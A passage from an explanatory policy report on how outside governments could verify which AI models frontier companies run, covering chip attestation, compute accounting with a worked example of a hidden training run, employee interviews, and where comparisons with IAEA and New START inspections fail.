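3. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The random number prevents the company from replaying an old report.
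4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with the register.

Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips can sign reports about their own state, so the basic technique is commercially available. Using it to show that every answer from a public API came from registered weights would be much harder, because a large service spreads requests over thousands of chips and its software changes often.

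An outside government would also have to trust the chip manufacturer, which for most frontier models is an American company. Each attestation covers only one chip, so if a company provides them for 90,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors learn nothing about how the company uses the other 10,000.

### Accounting for computing power

The IAEA's method of comparing a country's supplies with its declared activities could work for computing power. Inspectors would calculate how much computing a company's chips could have done in a given period, then subtract the amounts the company says it used for customers, training and research, and the amount it says was left idle. Any computing still unaccounted for would be a sign of an undeclared model.

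Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. A secret training run uses 10,000 of the chips for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. That is 6.7% of the total, so it would stand out if the company's records were accurate to within 2%. But if the company declares 10% of its computing as "research", it could hide the run within those 21.6 million chip-hours. Inspectors would have to check a sample of the research jobs as well as the total.

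Inspectors could get the figures from the job logs and bills that companies already keep, though Brundage and colleagues reserve such close tracking for their third assurance level. They could check these records against electricity bills, chip purchases and contracts with other data centres. Some of those suppliers may be in the outside government's own country, where it can demand their records even if the AI company won't cooperate.

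A company could train a declared model further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, and get a stronger one for much less than the cost of training from scratch. Some important changes would therefore not appear in accounts that cover only large training runs.

### Asking employees

Employees know which models they use at work, and asking them requires no new technology. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include staff interviews and to cover models that a company uses only internally.

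Interviewing employees at random would be inefficient. If 50 people in a company of 5,000 know about a hidden model, 20 random interviews have only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors should instead ask to see the people who run the computing clusters, approve access to new models or investigate security incidents, and should interview each of them separately, without managers present. Someone who knows may still stay silent, so denials from five people who share a boss shouldn't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

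For Mills's article, journalists with no inspection powers found more than two dozen insiders who would talk about unreleased models, though the article doesn't give enough detail for an outside government to list those models. An official who receives a tip from an insider could use it as the IAEA uses information from third parties, by comparing it with what the company has declared and asking the company to explain any differences.

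Employees are more likely to speak if the law protects them. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. It also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An outside government has no right to those summaries. It could offer its own confidential reporting channel, but it couldn't easily protect someone in San Francisco from losing their job.

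### Where the comparison with missiles fails

AI models are harder to track than missiles, which are large, expensive and slow to build, and need launchers that are visible in satellite images. A company can copy a model's weights to another data centre before inspectors arrive. Satellite images also show data centres, but not which models are running inside them.

Exchanging information twice a year, as under New START, would also be too slow. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. An identity check could therefore expire whenever the company installs a new checkpoint, and a completeness statement whenever it finishes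 a large training run.

New START was also reciprocal. Each country opened its bases partly because it wanted to see the other's, and when Russia stopped sending data, the United States could withhold its own. Most outside governments have no frontier model to offer for inspection in return. They may have other things a company wants, such as customers, contracts or sites for data centres, but the company's own government could forbid the deal, as Washington's request over AISI's testing showed in September.

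Most access to AI models is voluntary. After Iraq lost a war, a Security Council resolution required it to admit inspectors, and it still turned them away from some sites. A company that doesn't want to discuss its internal models can usually decline to meet. An official who gets a meeting could start with a modest request, such as a list of every model that employees used during one week of the previous quarter. The official would pick the week at random after the company had agreed to answer, then ask to see the access logs for two days of that week.
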